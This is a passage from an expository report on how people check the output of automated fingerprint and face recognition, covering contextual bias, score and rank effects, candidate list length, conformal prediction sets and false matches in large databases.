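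The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards. They saw a clear detail in Mayfield's print, looked for it in the mark and found it in a smudge. The first examiner also reinterpreted five of his seven original points to fit Mayfield's print better, as Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues note in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (2014).

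The case is strong evidence that seeing a candidate can change what an expert finds in the query image, but much weaker evidence against showing ranks and scores. A panel of seven fingerprint experts convened by the FBI soon after the error blamed the power of the computer match and the pressure of a high-profile case. The panel also thought that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had tainted the later checks. But the Inspector General's investigators, who had more time and more evidence, did not find enough evidence to show that pressure or the checking procedure had caused the error. They listed "excessive faith" in the search technology among the explanations that had not contributed. The candidate list gave no names, and the first examiner knew only an identification number and which finger the print came from. If the appearance of Mayfield's print misled him, it could have done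 so from any position on a shuffled list.

### Fingerprint lists in a changed order

In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the list itself influences examiners by altering lists from an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) in what looked like ordinary casework. The 23 examiners were all qualified to testify in court, and none knew about the experiment. They compared prints remotely through software, which let the researchers change what the examiners received.

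The first experiment used 160 marks of medium or low quality. The researchers searched a database of just over 3,000 people to make lists of ten candidates for half of the marks and lists of 20 for the other half. They put the true match into about half of the lists that examiners received, in one of four places: at the top, second or third, eighth or fifteenth, or last. Different examiners got the same mark with the match in different places, so the researchers could compare decisions about the same pair of prints. Examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, and together they made 55,200.

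Examiners missed the true match in 502 of 1,832 comparisons, or 27.4 per cent, by calling it either a different finger or inconclusive.

| Place of the true match | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

These differences are not statistically significant, so position had no clear effect on missed matches overall. But examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was at the top, and comparisons that took less time were more often wrong. In quick comparisons, examiners were more likely to miss a match below the top than one at the top, but in slow comparisons this difference disappeared and, in the researchers' statistical model, slightly reversed. Haste may have caused the misses, but examiners may also have quickly dismissed prints that looked unpromising for some other reason. Dror and Wertheim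 say they can't tell from their data which came first.

There were only 49 false identifications, or 0.09 per cent of all comparisons. The researchers set aside 37 of these as possible slips because the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which can't be right and may have come from a double click. The remaining 12 were 0.02 per cent of comparisons, or about one for every 300 lists. The rate per list is more useful to the person whose print is on file. With or without the possible slips, the errors clustered on the first and second candidates.

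The clustering could reflect similarity rather than position, since the software puts the most similar prints first and examiners would be expected to confuse those most often. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners chose a wrong print near the top even when the true match, which should resemble the mark more, was further down. This happened in all four false identifications on 20-candidate lists that contained the match. But it doesn't rule out similarity as the cause, because only the true match had been moved. The first wrong candidate was presumably still the one most like the mark, and an examiner could mistake it for the match and separately fail to recognise the true one. All four errors also disappear when the possible slips are excluded.

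### What happened when the scores changed

Two further experiments used the same basic design with new prints. In one, the researchers widened the range of displayed scores on some lists, raising the high scores and lowering the low ones. On some lists they also assigned candidates to ranks and scores at random. The other combined these changes with moving the true match.

| What the researchers changed | True matches missed | False identifications |
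|---|---|---|
| Place of the true match | 502 of 1,832 (27.4%) | 49 |
| Scores and order | 304 of 1,224 (24.8%) | 31 |
| Scores, order and place of the true match | 285 of 1,832 (15.6%) | 22 |

Widening the scores had no significant overall effect on missed matches in either experiment, which is why the researchers concluded that rank influences examiners more than scores do. But in the second experiment, examiners missed fewer matches that had high scores, and working quickly harmed those comparisons less. The researchers presume this was because examiners deferred to the score, though high scores also tend to go with easy matches, which may explain part of it. In the third experiment, examiners spent longer on candidates with higher scores.

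The evidence on rank is also mixed. In the second experiment, random reordering raised the odds of missing a match by nearly half, calculated from the published coefficient, and made false identifications significantly more likely on the ten-candidate lists. False identifications still clustered near the top when the analysis allowed for reordering, which makes position itself a more plausible cause. However, 31 errors were too few to examine the reordered lists separately. In the third experiment, neither random order nor the place of the true match had a significant overall effect on misses. Examiners in the first experiment had spent extra time on top candidates, but this did not recur in the third.

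All three experiments tested misleading lists, which the examiners believed the software had ranked in the usual way. If they did worse when the ranking was false, they were probably using it, but this doesn't show how they would perform with lists they knew to be random. The error rates also aren't a good guide to casework, because the marks were difficult and the database was tiny compared with the tens of millions of prints a national system searches, so it would have contained fewer close look-alikes.

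### Verdicts and scores beside faces

An explicit verdict influences the operator more directly than a place on a list does. In the paper survey by Howard and colleagues, labels such as "same person" shifted volunteers' response bias but did not measurably change their sensitivity. The group that judged the same faces without labels is the best available comparison for a system that hides its verdict, since a search normally shows the operator only candidates that it proposes as matches.

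Volunteers who saw no label accepted 70 per cent of true pairs and 19 per cent of false ones, compared with 72 and 25 per cent for those who saw "same person". Hiding the label would therefore stop six more of every 100 wrong matches from getting through, but lose two more of every 100 correct ones. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but a police force might gladly accept that trade-off.

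Fysh and Bindemann suggested that such labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues disagree, because distracted people should become worse at telling faces apart, and these volunteers did not. The labels seem to have acted later, when people decided how much similarity was enough to call two faces a match. Near the middle of the seven-point scale, the effect was as large as a full step, for example from "I am not sure" to somewhat certain that both pictures showed the same person.

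People's stated trust was a poor guide to how much the labels influenced them. Of those asked, 8 per cent said they did not trust a computer to identify a person and 18 per cent said they did not trust a human to do so, yet the labels had the same effect whether they were said to come from a computer or a human.

Scores can influence judgments too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 online volunteers three candidates alongside a surveillance picture of a robber. Each candidate had a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

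| Score shown | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Volunteers reported that the same face looked more like the robber's when it had a higher score, but the score did not appear to make them more likely to choose that candidate. None of the three candidates was the robber, yet 74 per cent of volunteers picked one of them.

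In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with short biographies, again assigned at random. Of the volunteers who chose someone, 51 per cent chose the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, 26 per cent the one who had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and 23 per cent the one who had served in the military. Hiding scores but showing a criminal record would therefore leave in place what may be the stronger influence. The two tasks are only roughly comparable, because all the faces in the first were White and all those in the second were Black. The volunteers also paid poor attention. When tested on six simple statements about what they had seen, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes.

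### Why scores may sway some people more than others

These experiments leave open whether scores bias experts as well as amateurs. Scores changed the volunteers' ratings but not their identifications, and the fingerprint study did not ask for ratings. Dror and Wertheim point out that a bias can affect how someone reaches a decision without changing the decision, as long as it does not push them past their cut-off. The scores may have influenced the examiners in a similar way, but too slightly to change which of the three possible answers they gave.

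Even so, examiners probably resist scores better than untrained reviewers do. They routinely compare ridges point by point, whereas an untrained reviewer relies mostly on an overall impression of a face, which is easier to sway. Stewart and Kukucka cite some evidence that professional face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match. The form of the score may also matter, since a face score of 98 out of 100 looks like near certainty, while the fingerprint scores ran into the thousands on a scale with no obvious meaning. The examiners could also already see from the order of the list which prints the software rated highest, so the number beside each print added little information.

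Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. Expertise does not reliably protect people from being misled. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which misleading information affected experienced crime-scene investigators as much as students. They also note that many police users of face recognition have had no training in comparing faces, so findings from volunteers may apply to them fairly well.

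### Marking the query image before seeing any candidate

The remedy that best fits the Mayfield error is to have the operator record the features of the query image before seeing any candidates. Fingerprint specialists call this a linear procedure. The examiner may revise the recorded features later but must document each change, so that a colleague can see which features the examiner found from the query image alone and which only after the comparison.

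Ulery and colleagues used software that enforced this order. They gave each of 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints, 17 from the same finger and five from different fingers, without telling them the proportions. The examiners marked points in the latent mark, then saw the candidate's print beside it and could revise those points before deciding. The software kept both versions. The table shows the main outcomes among the 2,957 comparisons analyzed. The last column gives new points as a percentage of those first marked.

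| Outcome | Comparisons with points added or deleted | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identification (1,695) | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Inconclusive, same finger (544) | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Inconclusive, different fingers (150) | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Correct exclusion (427) | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| False identification (1) | Changed | 76.5% |

The single false identification resembles an extreme form of the Mayfield error. The examiner marked 17 points, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13 after seeing the candidate. None of the ten other examiners who saw the same pair identified it. A reviewer comparing the two sets of markings would have had an obvious reason to stop the result. However, this examiner kept none of the original points in 16 of 22 comparisons, so careless work explains the error at least as well as bias does.

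Changes alone don't indicate a mistake, since examiners made them in nine out of ten correct identifications. A clear print can help an examiner notice a real feature they missed in a poor mark. The table supports this, because even when examiners reached no conclusion, they added more points if the prints came from the same finger. A panel that reviewed a sample of the changes found most reasonable, but also found a few points that no one could have detected without the candidate's print.

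A ban on changes would therefore discard useful evidence. It makes more sense to keep both versions and look closely at identifications that depend on late additions. Among 140 identifications that were based on eight or fewer matching points, 93 included at least one point the examiner added after seeing the candidate. A second examiner who starts with the unmarked image could check whether those points are there.

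Marking features takes effort and may alter decisions. Examiners found exclusions and inconclusive comparisons harder when they had to mark features. They also identified people from marks they had at first thought good enough only to rule someone out. When the candidate was the right person, this happened in 26 per cent of such cases, compared with 1.8 per cent in an earlier study by the same team that did not require marking. These identifications were correct, but the increase suggests that collecting matching points can make an examiner more willing to declare a match.

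A face reviewer could use the same method by noting the shape of an ear or the position of a scar before opening the candidate list. A radar operator could mark the masts before seeing the label "frigate". The method would work best in both cases where the feature is visible but easy to reinterpret. Neither Ulery and colleagues nor the face researchers tested these uses.

### Shuffled lists and delayed disclosure

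Marking the query first protects the operator's reading of that image, but the operator still has to compare it with the candidates. To keep the software's ranking from influencing that comparison, the system can show the candidates in random order and without scores. Stewart and Kukucka call this the most cautious approach to face searches, and they would also remove biographical details. In a milder version, the system reveals the ranks and scores once the operator has recorded a decision. The operator may then change the decision, but the record has to show both the original and the revision.

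Delayed disclosure keeps the system's information without letting it count twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of a candidate being the right person are 1 to 20 before anyone compares the pictures. The software's score makes a match nine times as likely, and the operator's comparison makes it another four times as likely. If the two are independent, the odds become:

1/20 × 9 × 4 = 36 to 20

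That is a 64 per cent chance of a match. But suppose that the operator saw the score first, and that the images alone would have justified a factor of only two. The odds should then be 18 to 20, a 47 per cent chance. The agency's estimate is too high because it counted the score twice, once directly and once through the operator's impression.

Recording the operator's judgment first prevents this mistake, but it does not make the two opinions fully independent, because the same features of a picture can mislead both software and people. Howard and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement for forensic work, in which a third party combines the examiner's answer with the algorithm's so the examiner never has to weigh the two.

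Stewart and Kukucka would also add a few faces of people who can't be guilty, such as similar-looking people who had died before the crime. A reviewer who chose one would be wrong, so the agency could estimate how often its reviewers make false identifications. The agency would have to label these faces securely in its own records, since a reviewer's mistake could otherwise turn a test picture into a lead.

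### What operators lose when the ranking disappears

Dror and Wertheim note that most true matches found through fingerprint searches are the top-ranked candidate, and that examiners may work more efficiently if they concentrate on the highest ranks. They say it is "far from clear" that showing candidates in random order would be an improvement, and decline to recommend it without research on whether the benefit of the ranking outweighs the bias it introduces.

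How much time shuffling the list adds depends on the rules for searching it. Suppose that a list of 20 contains the true match, which is first in 80 per cent of cases and equally likely to be in any other position in the rest. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the match needs three comparisons on average, or 10.5 if the list is shuffled. An examiner who has to judge all 20 candidates, as in Dror and Wertheim's experiments, makes 20 comparisons either way, but with a shuffled list can no longer give the most likely candidate the most care. Experiments on list length are needed to find out how many candidates an examiner can compare carefully.

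Operators also use confidence to decide which results to check first, and the chest x-ray study suggests it can be a useful guide. A radar operator with 30 possible launchers and two minutes can't form an unaided opinion of each one.

The system can use scores to decide which cases need a person and which need an expert, then hide the scores from whoever judges the images. If it sends only high-scoring cases to a particular reviewer, however, the reviewer will soon work out that every case they receive scored high. Mixing in some lower-scoring cases would weaken that clue but create more work.

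Withholding the answer also assumes that the operator can reach one alone. A fingerprint examiner can compare two prints without help, and an experienced naval operator can often suggest a class of ship, but someone who can't tell one flycatcher from another has no useful first judgment to record. To supply the knowledge they lack, the software could present several possible species in random order and ask them to compare the image with each before it reveals its top choice.

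## How many candidates an operator can usefully check

A longer candidate list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also gives the operator more wrong answers to choose from. Police forces use lists of very different lengths. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Italian police system always lists 50 faces. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a list of 243 in the case of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested in the United States.

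### The arithmetic of a longer list

Suppose that an operator wrongly accepts each wrong candidate with a probability of 0.02, regardless of what they decided about the others. They get through a list of k wrong candidates without a mistake only if they reject every one, so:

chance of at least one false acceptance = 1 − 0.98^k

Suppose also that, when the right person is on file, the software lists them in 90 per cent of searches that return ten candidates, and slightly more often with longer lists. The figures in the middle column of the table are invented, and those in the last column are calculated from the formula.

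| Candidates | Right person listed, if on file | At least one false acceptance, if all candidates are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 18% |
| 50 | 94% | 64% |
| 100 | 95% | 87% |

Showing the operator 50 candidates instead of 10 puts the right person on the list in four more of every 100 searches for people who are on file. It also means that the operator wrongly accepts somebody in about 45 more of every 100 searches for people who are not on file.

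This exaggerates the danger, because mistakes are not independent. A blurred query makes every candidate hard to rule out, and some operators accept faces much more readily than others. Suppose that half of all queries are so clear that nobody accepts a wrong candidate, while for the other half the chance of accepting each wrong candidate is 0.04. The average is still 0.02, but the chance of a false acceptance on a list of 50 drops from 64 to 44 per cent, because the mistakes are concentrated on fewer lists.

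The error rate isn't constant either. The software puts the most similar candidates first, so the eightieth should be easier to reject than the second. If the rate is 0.02 for the first ten candidates and 0.002 for the rest, the chance of a false acceptance is 25 per cent for a list of 50 and 32 per cent for a list of 100, compared with 64 and 87 per cent in the table. (A very large database can fill even the lower ranks with close look-alikes, so the rate may fall more slowly there.)

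Two earlier experiments that Naser and colleagues cite show how far off the simple formula can be. In one, people wrongly matched a single face to the target 15 per cent of the time, and wrongly chose someone from a list of ten 37 per cent of the time. If each of the ten faces had carried a separate 15 per cent risk, the second figure would have been 80 per cent. In the other, by the same researchers, the rates were 22 per cent for one face and 23 per cent for ten. The single faces may have resembled the target more closely than most of the ten did, which would explain part of the gap between the formula and the results.

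The 2 per cent starting figure also depends on who is checking. Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint examiners made false identifications in 0.09 per cent of comparisons. At that rate, even if the errors were independent, an examiner checking a list of 100 candidates would make at least one false identification less than 9 per cent of the time.

### When one more candidate is worth showing

The trade-off can be worked out one candidate at a time. The next candidate down the list is worth showing if

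g × h × B > f × C + T

Here g is the chance that this candidate is the right one, h is the chance that the operator would recognise it if it is, and B is the value of a correct match. The term f is the chance that the candidate is wrong and the operator accepts it anyway, C is the harm from a wrong match, and T is the value of the time the comparison takes.

In the invented table, ranks 11 to 50 add four percentage points over 40 candidates, so g is 0.001. With h at 0.7 and f at 0.002, and ignoring time, an extra candidate is worth showing only if the harm from a wrong match is less than about a third of the benefit from a correct one. For ranks 51 to 100, g is 0.0002, and the harm would have to be less than 7 per cent of the benefit. A police force that treats a match as a tip, and drops it after one phone call if it doesn't hold up, might meet the first condition, but a force that makes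 arrests based on a match would not.

These values of g apply to searches for people who are on file. If only one search in ten is for someone on file, g is a tenth as large, while f hardly changes.

An agency can estimate g from its own records. Noyes and Hill summarise an evaluation of South Wales Police in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*. The force's software returned 200 candidates from a database of about 45,000 custody pictures. Between October 2017 and March 2018, 73 per cent of the query images that the software accepted led to a possible match that an operator confirmed. That match was at rank 1 in 60 per cent of these cases and among the first ten in 90 per cent.

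In every 100 searches, operators found about 66 possible matches in the first ten places and about seven in the other 190. If they looked at every face, they checked 15 faces for each possible match in the top ten and about 2,600 for each one below it. Nobody verified the operators' decisions, so the true value of the lower ranks is uncertain. Some of the seven may have been mistakes, but operators may also have missed real matches far down the list.

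Better software further weakens the case for long lists. Noyes and Hill describe a 2018 algorithm that put the right person first in over 95 per cent of searches in five of six tests, and in the top ten in over 98 per cent. Grother (2026) put his own 2004 portrait into a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photographs of himself. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first for most of the pictures he shows, including one in full profile. For one of the others, the portrait was not in the top 50, and for another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15. These are one man's photographs, but they suggest that when current software misses, it can miss by so much that 40 extra candidates don't help.

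### Eight faces from a passport database

Even a short list can be too hard to check accurately. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the lists that Australian passport officers use to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight that looked most like the applicant. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older passport photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces so that position gave no clue. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

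In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They were right 45.1 per cent of the time for applicants in their forties, 41.1 per cent for adolescents and young adults, and 39.0 per cent for children. The children's faces had changed a lot between photographs, and the older adults' photographs were almost ten years apart on average.

The second experiment included people who do this for a living. Everyone had 18 seconds per list, or just over two seconds per face.

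| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent, more than either of the first two groups, but would never have caught a fraud. The passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work and averaged eight years in the job, but length of service made no difference to accuracy. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them.

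The examiners found the applicant about 18 percentage points more often than the other groups when the applicant was on the list, and wrongly chose someone about 25 points less often when the applicant wasn't. When the applicant was on the list, the examiners picked the wrong face less often, but mistakenly said "not there" about as often as everyone else. Their advantage was therefore in rejecting look-alikes, the skill that matters most with a longer list. Because there were only seven examiners, the size of this advantage is uncertain, and the experiment doesn't show whether it came from training or natural ability.

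Half of the lists in the test contained a match, far more than in daily work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At 60 lists a day, an officer would see a fraud about once every seven working days, even if every fraudster had an older photograph on file. If the officer wrongly chose a face on 20 per cent of the other lists, a rate invented for illustration, there would be about 80 false alarms for each real case. Officers who see so few matches probably become reluctant to report any, which reduces false alarms but lets more frauds through.

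### Ten, fifty and a hundred faces

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) varied the length of the candidate list in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, first with inexperienced reviewers and then with experienced ones. Argueta and colleagues describe the experienced group as Australian government employees who worked as face examiners and judged lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. In both groups, lists of 100 led to more false alarms and fewer hits. Reviewers also took longer over these lists and were less confident in their answers.

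The fall in hits matters more than the rise in false alarms, because it removes the reason for having a long list. The rule for adding a candidate assumed that the operator's chance of recognising the right person stays the same however many others are on the screen. If that chance falls as the list grows, each extra candidate makes the operator more likely to miss the right person even when that person was already on the shorter list. In the invented table, a list of ten includes the right person in 90 of every 100 searches for people on file, and an operator who recognises 70 per cent of them finds 63. A list of 100 includes the right person in 95 searches, but the operator finds fewer than 63 if recognition drops to 66 per cent, so a loss of four percentage points cancels the benefit of the 90 extra candidates.

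Heyer and colleagues also found that accurate answers came quickly. When the search failed, people went on to guess, and the guesses were often wrong. This is compatible with the fingerprint experiments, in which examiners who hurried made more mistakes, because those experiments measured the time spent on one pair of prints. Heyer and colleagues timed the search of the whole list, which ends early when a face stands out as a match. An operator who has gone through 100 faces without finding one that stands out has some reason to think that the person isn't among them.

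Other things besides length can make a list hard to check, as the experiment by Naser and colleagues shows. They imitated the Italian police system by giving 180 volunteers lists of 50 faces. Half of the lists included the target. The volunteers studied the target for five seconds, went through the list within three and a half minutes, and could display any face next to the target. In the three groups that saw no similarity percentages, people correctly identified the target on 56 to 66 per cent of the lists that included it. They wrongly chose someone on 24 to 39 per cent of the lists that didn't.

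These volunteers were right more often with 50 faces than the Australian students were with eight. The Italian faces came from a small, partly computer-generated collection. The Australian faces were the closest matches among more than a million passport photographs, and the photographs of the true matches were years old. A short list of close look-alikes can evidently be harder to check than a long list of weaker ones, so a maximum list length that works for one database needs retesting when the database or the software changes.

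The arrangement of faces on the screen may also matter. When the target was missing, volunteers who saw several faces at once chose a wrong one 28 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those who saw four at a time in a column and 40 per cent for those who saw one at a time. Only the difference between 28 and 41 per cent was statistically significant, and each combination of layout and instructions had just 20 people. Volunteers who called up more side-by-side comparisons also chose more wrong faces. The comparisons may not have caused the errors, because people who can't find a match have more reason to keep comparing, which would fit the failed searches that Heyer and colleagues describe.

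### Fixed lists, thresholds and prediction sets

A candidate list of fixed length doesn't adjust to how hard the query is. If the list is always ten long, the operator gets ten candidates whether one scores far above the rest or 30 score almost the same. A score threshold lets the length vary, but can leave the list empty.

NIST writes the rate at which searches miss a person on file as FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people on file, R the number of candidates the operator examines and T the threshold. It writes the false positive rate as FPIR(N, T), without R, because a search for someone who isn't on file counts as one false positive whether it returns one wrong candidate or 200. A buyer who compares systems by this rate alone would not see that a long list gives the operator more work and more chances to make a mistake.

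For classification, a third option is the prediction set, a list of possible labels that gets longer as the software's uncertainty increases. These lists contain the true label at a rate the designer chooses, called the coverage.

| | Fixed list | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer chooses | The number of candidates | How similar a candidate must be | How often the list should contain the true label |
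| The length | Never changes | Varies, and can be zero | Varies with the software's uncertainty |
| If the right answer is not on file | The list is full of wrong candidates | The list may be empty | The coverage no longer means anything |

A search system can combine the first two by listing only candidates above a threshold and never more than ten of them.

### How to build a prediction set

The usual method is conformal prediction, which works with any classifier that gives each label a score p between 0 and 1. The designer needs a number of calibration images, n, with known labels, and decides what share of misses, α, is acceptable. There are four steps:

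1. Run the classifier on every calibration image and calculate 1 − p(true label). The result is small if the classifier favoured the true label and close to 1 if it had almost ruled it out.
2. Put these n numbers in order, starting with the smallest.
3. Take the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For each new image, keep every label for which 1 − p is no higher than the cut-off.

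With 99 calibration images and an α of 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the designer takes the 90th number. If this is 0.85, the software keeps every label with a p of at least 0.15. A clear radar picture might get 0.93 for "frigate", and the software would list only that label. For a poorer picture with 0.45 for "frigate", 0.30 for "destroyer" and 0.15 for "auxiliary", it would list all three.

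The method works because the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. Its value of 1 − p(true label) is therefore equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among the other 99 values, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest. The classifier's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, but the lists become longer if the scores are poor.

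This 90 per cent is an average over many possible sets of calibration images. With only 99 images, a particular system's actual coverage will be between about 87 and 93 per cent roughly two thirds of the time. More calibration images narrow the range.

The list can also be empty for the least certain pictures, when an operator would expect a long one. If a picture is so bad that ten classes each get a score of 0.10, none reaches the 0.15 threshold, and the software lists nothing. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) suggest letting the person choose from all labels when this happens.

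### Making people choose from the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also ran an experiment in which 2,751 participants made 194,407 decisions labelling photographs with the help of prediction sets. The strict rule required participants to choose a label from the set, while under the lenient rule the system encouraged them to do so but let them enter any other label.

People were more accurate when they had to choose a label from the software's set than when they could also choose one outside it. This is surprising, because people restricted to the set cannot answer correctly when it lacks the true label. Apparently, people who were allowed to choose outside the set often did so when the true label was in it. To benefit from that option, they would have needed to be good at recognizing when the software had missed the true label.

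The researchers looked for the α at which people made the fewest mistakes, rather than fixing the coverage in advance. A small α gives long sets that seldom omit the true label, while a larger α gives shorter sets that are easier to choose from but omit it more often. Testing each value separately would have taken a great many decisions, so they assumed that someone who picks the right label from a set of five would also have picked it from any smaller part of that set that still contained it. The sets for different values of α nest inside one another, so one answer gives information about several values.

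*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) checked a weaker form of this assumption on data from the same experiment. On average, people were more accurate with smaller sets, provided the sets contained the true label, across pictures of different difficulty and people of different ability. That condition is essential because a list of one is the easiest to use when it is right but gives the operator nothing to compare when it is wrong, as in the bird experiment by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues.

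Under the strict rule, a set with a single label also leaves the person no decision to make, so part of the measured accuracy comes from the software alone. This defeats the purpose of having an operator check the result, though it may be fine for sorting photographs.

### When a prediction set does harm

A person who would have been right alone can be wrong because the set of candidates left out the true label. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm* calls this counterfactual harm. In one of its tests, simulated experts were right 77.1 per cent of the time without help. If such experts had to choose from sets that included the true label 90 per cent of the time, and the omissions were unrelated to which pictures the experts found hard, the sets would turn 7.7 per cent of all decisions from right to wrong. To match their unaided accuracy, the experts would have to be right about 86 per cent of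 the time on the remaining pictures. The harm would be smaller if the software left out the true label mostly on pictures that the experts would have got wrong anyway.

The best length also depends on what the operator can do with a list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers two simplified decision-makers: an expert verifier, who recognises the true label whenever it is in the list, and a random guesser, who picks a label from the list at random. If one system always shows three labels and has 90 per cent coverage, while another shows one label and has 80 per cent coverage, the verifier is right 90 per cent of the time with the first system and 80 per cent with the second. The guesser is right 30 per cent of the time with the first and 80 per cent with the second. Real operators are somewhere in between, and a trainee is closer to the guesser than an experienced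 colleague is. The paper also notes that people interpret prediction sets in different ways, citing 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues among other work.

Coverage can be high on average but very poor for rare classes. Suppose that 95 of every 100 ships are frigates, with 94 per cent coverage, and the other five are destroyers, with 14 per cent coverage. The average is 90 per cent, as the designer specified, yet an operator who has to choose from the set will misidentify at least 86 per cent of the destroyers. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* tests an adjusted method in simulations. The method raised accuracy for the classes with the worst results and lowered it only slightly for those with the best. A navy looking for one unusual ship among hundreds of ordinary ones should ask for the coverage of each class.

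A set also leaves out information that the operator could use. A list of "frigate, destroyer, auxiliary" looks the same whether the scores were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 or almost equal. Coverage of 90 per cent is an average over many images, so short lists may contain the true label more often than that and long ones less often. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues, for reasons like these, that the best way to use a prediction set is "underdefined". If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, an operator who sees them can weigh them against how serious each mistake would be, whereas an operator who sees only the set has to guess which label is most likely.

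### When the right answer may not be on file

The guarantee behind a prediction set assumes that each image's true label is one the software knows. The method starts by calculating 1 − p(true label), which is undefined for a person who is not in the reference set. A designer who measured coverage on people who were on file therefore can't assume it will hold in a police search, where the person may not be on file.

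Suppose a face-search system lists the right person in 90 per cent of searches for people on file, and 30 per cent of searches are for such people. The list will then contain the right person in 27 of every 100 searches. In the other 73, it will be empty or contain only wrong people. An operator who reads "90 per cent coverage" on the screen would think the list usually contains the right person.

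A short list can also mislead. If the software rescales its scores to add up to 1 over the people on file, they add up to 1 even when the person in the image isn't on file. One close look-alike might then get 0.8 and appear alone on the list, which makes the match look nearly certain.

A designer could add "not on file" as a label and include unknown people among the calibration images. That would restore the guarantee only while the share of unknown people stayed the same, and the share would change if a police force began searching for tourists or for teenagers without a record. It is safer to report separately how often the list includes the right person when they are on file and how often it is empty when they aren't. The second rate requires a threshold, since a list of fixed length is never empty.

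No threshold will catch every unknown face, so the operator needs to be able to answer "none of these". The strict rule succeeded when participants were labelling photographs and the true label was nearly always available somewhere. In a police search, however, forcing the operator to choose would produce a false identification whenever the person was missing from the list.

Participants in the passport experiments could always say that the applicant was absent, but they still chose wrong faces very often. Offering a "none of these" answer therefore isn't enough, and operators should also be able to give it as easily as they accept a candidate. If accepting takes one click but "none of these" requires scrolling past 50 faces and writing a justification, tired operators will have a reason to pick the closest face, even if it's a poor match. A separate "cannot tell" answer would keep poor pictures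 from counting as evidence that the person isn't on file.

The system could also show the list in parts. The operator would see up to ten candidates, record an answer for them, and request more only if the case justified the extra risk. "None of these" would then be a normal step in the search rather than a failure, and the record would show how far down the list any match was.

White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff check at work, to find out how many of these matches staff miss. The test faces that Stewart and Kukucka propose would measure how often staff wrongly accept a face as a match.

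## Why look-alikes from large databases are hard to reject

A database search picks, from perhaps millions of people, those who most resemble the person in the query image, so a wrong candidate can pass even a careful side-by-side comparison of the faces. The same comparison is a good check when the candidate is a random stranger, because few strangers look much alike.

### How false matches multiply

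The average number of wrong candidates above the threshold grows in proportion to the database:

expected false matches = database size × false match rate

At a false match rate of one in a million, searching 24,000 images produces one false match in about 42 searches on average, while searching 40 million images produces an average of 40 false matches per search. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search that led to the arrest of Robert Williams covered about 49 million images.

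Agencies can set a stricter threshold, but a large enough database cancels the benefit. ROC, the company whose algorithm put Williams on the candidate list, argued in a talk at a NIST conference that tests should start measuring false match rates of one in ten million and one in a hundred million. Even at one in a hundred million, 40 million images give 0.4 false matches per search, and the chance of at least one is:

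1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^40,000,000 ≈ 33 per cent

Clearview AI's database, the largest that Argueta and colleagues mention, has over 70 billion images. At the same rate, a search of it would return about 700 false matches.

The formula is only a rough guide because some strangers are much more likely to match than others. Doubling the number of men on file makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women. Large databases also contain relatives, and according to Grother, 0.7 per cent of Americans have an identical twin. Some apparent false matches are correct because the same person is on file under two identities.

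The operator's difficulty depends on how many wrong candidates there are and how similar the best one is. Research reviewed by Argueta and colleagues found that strangers' scores rise as a database grows, while the right person's scores stay about the same. The Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are* reports that algorithms and 4,000 people generally agreed on which faces were alike, so a stranger who scores high will usually look similar to the operator too.

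### Why laboratory rates don't carry over to surveillance pictures

Developers usually measure false match rates on clear photographs. According to the National Academies, the best algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9 per cent of searches of 12 million police mugshots, but accuracy falls sharply when the photographer has less control over the picture.

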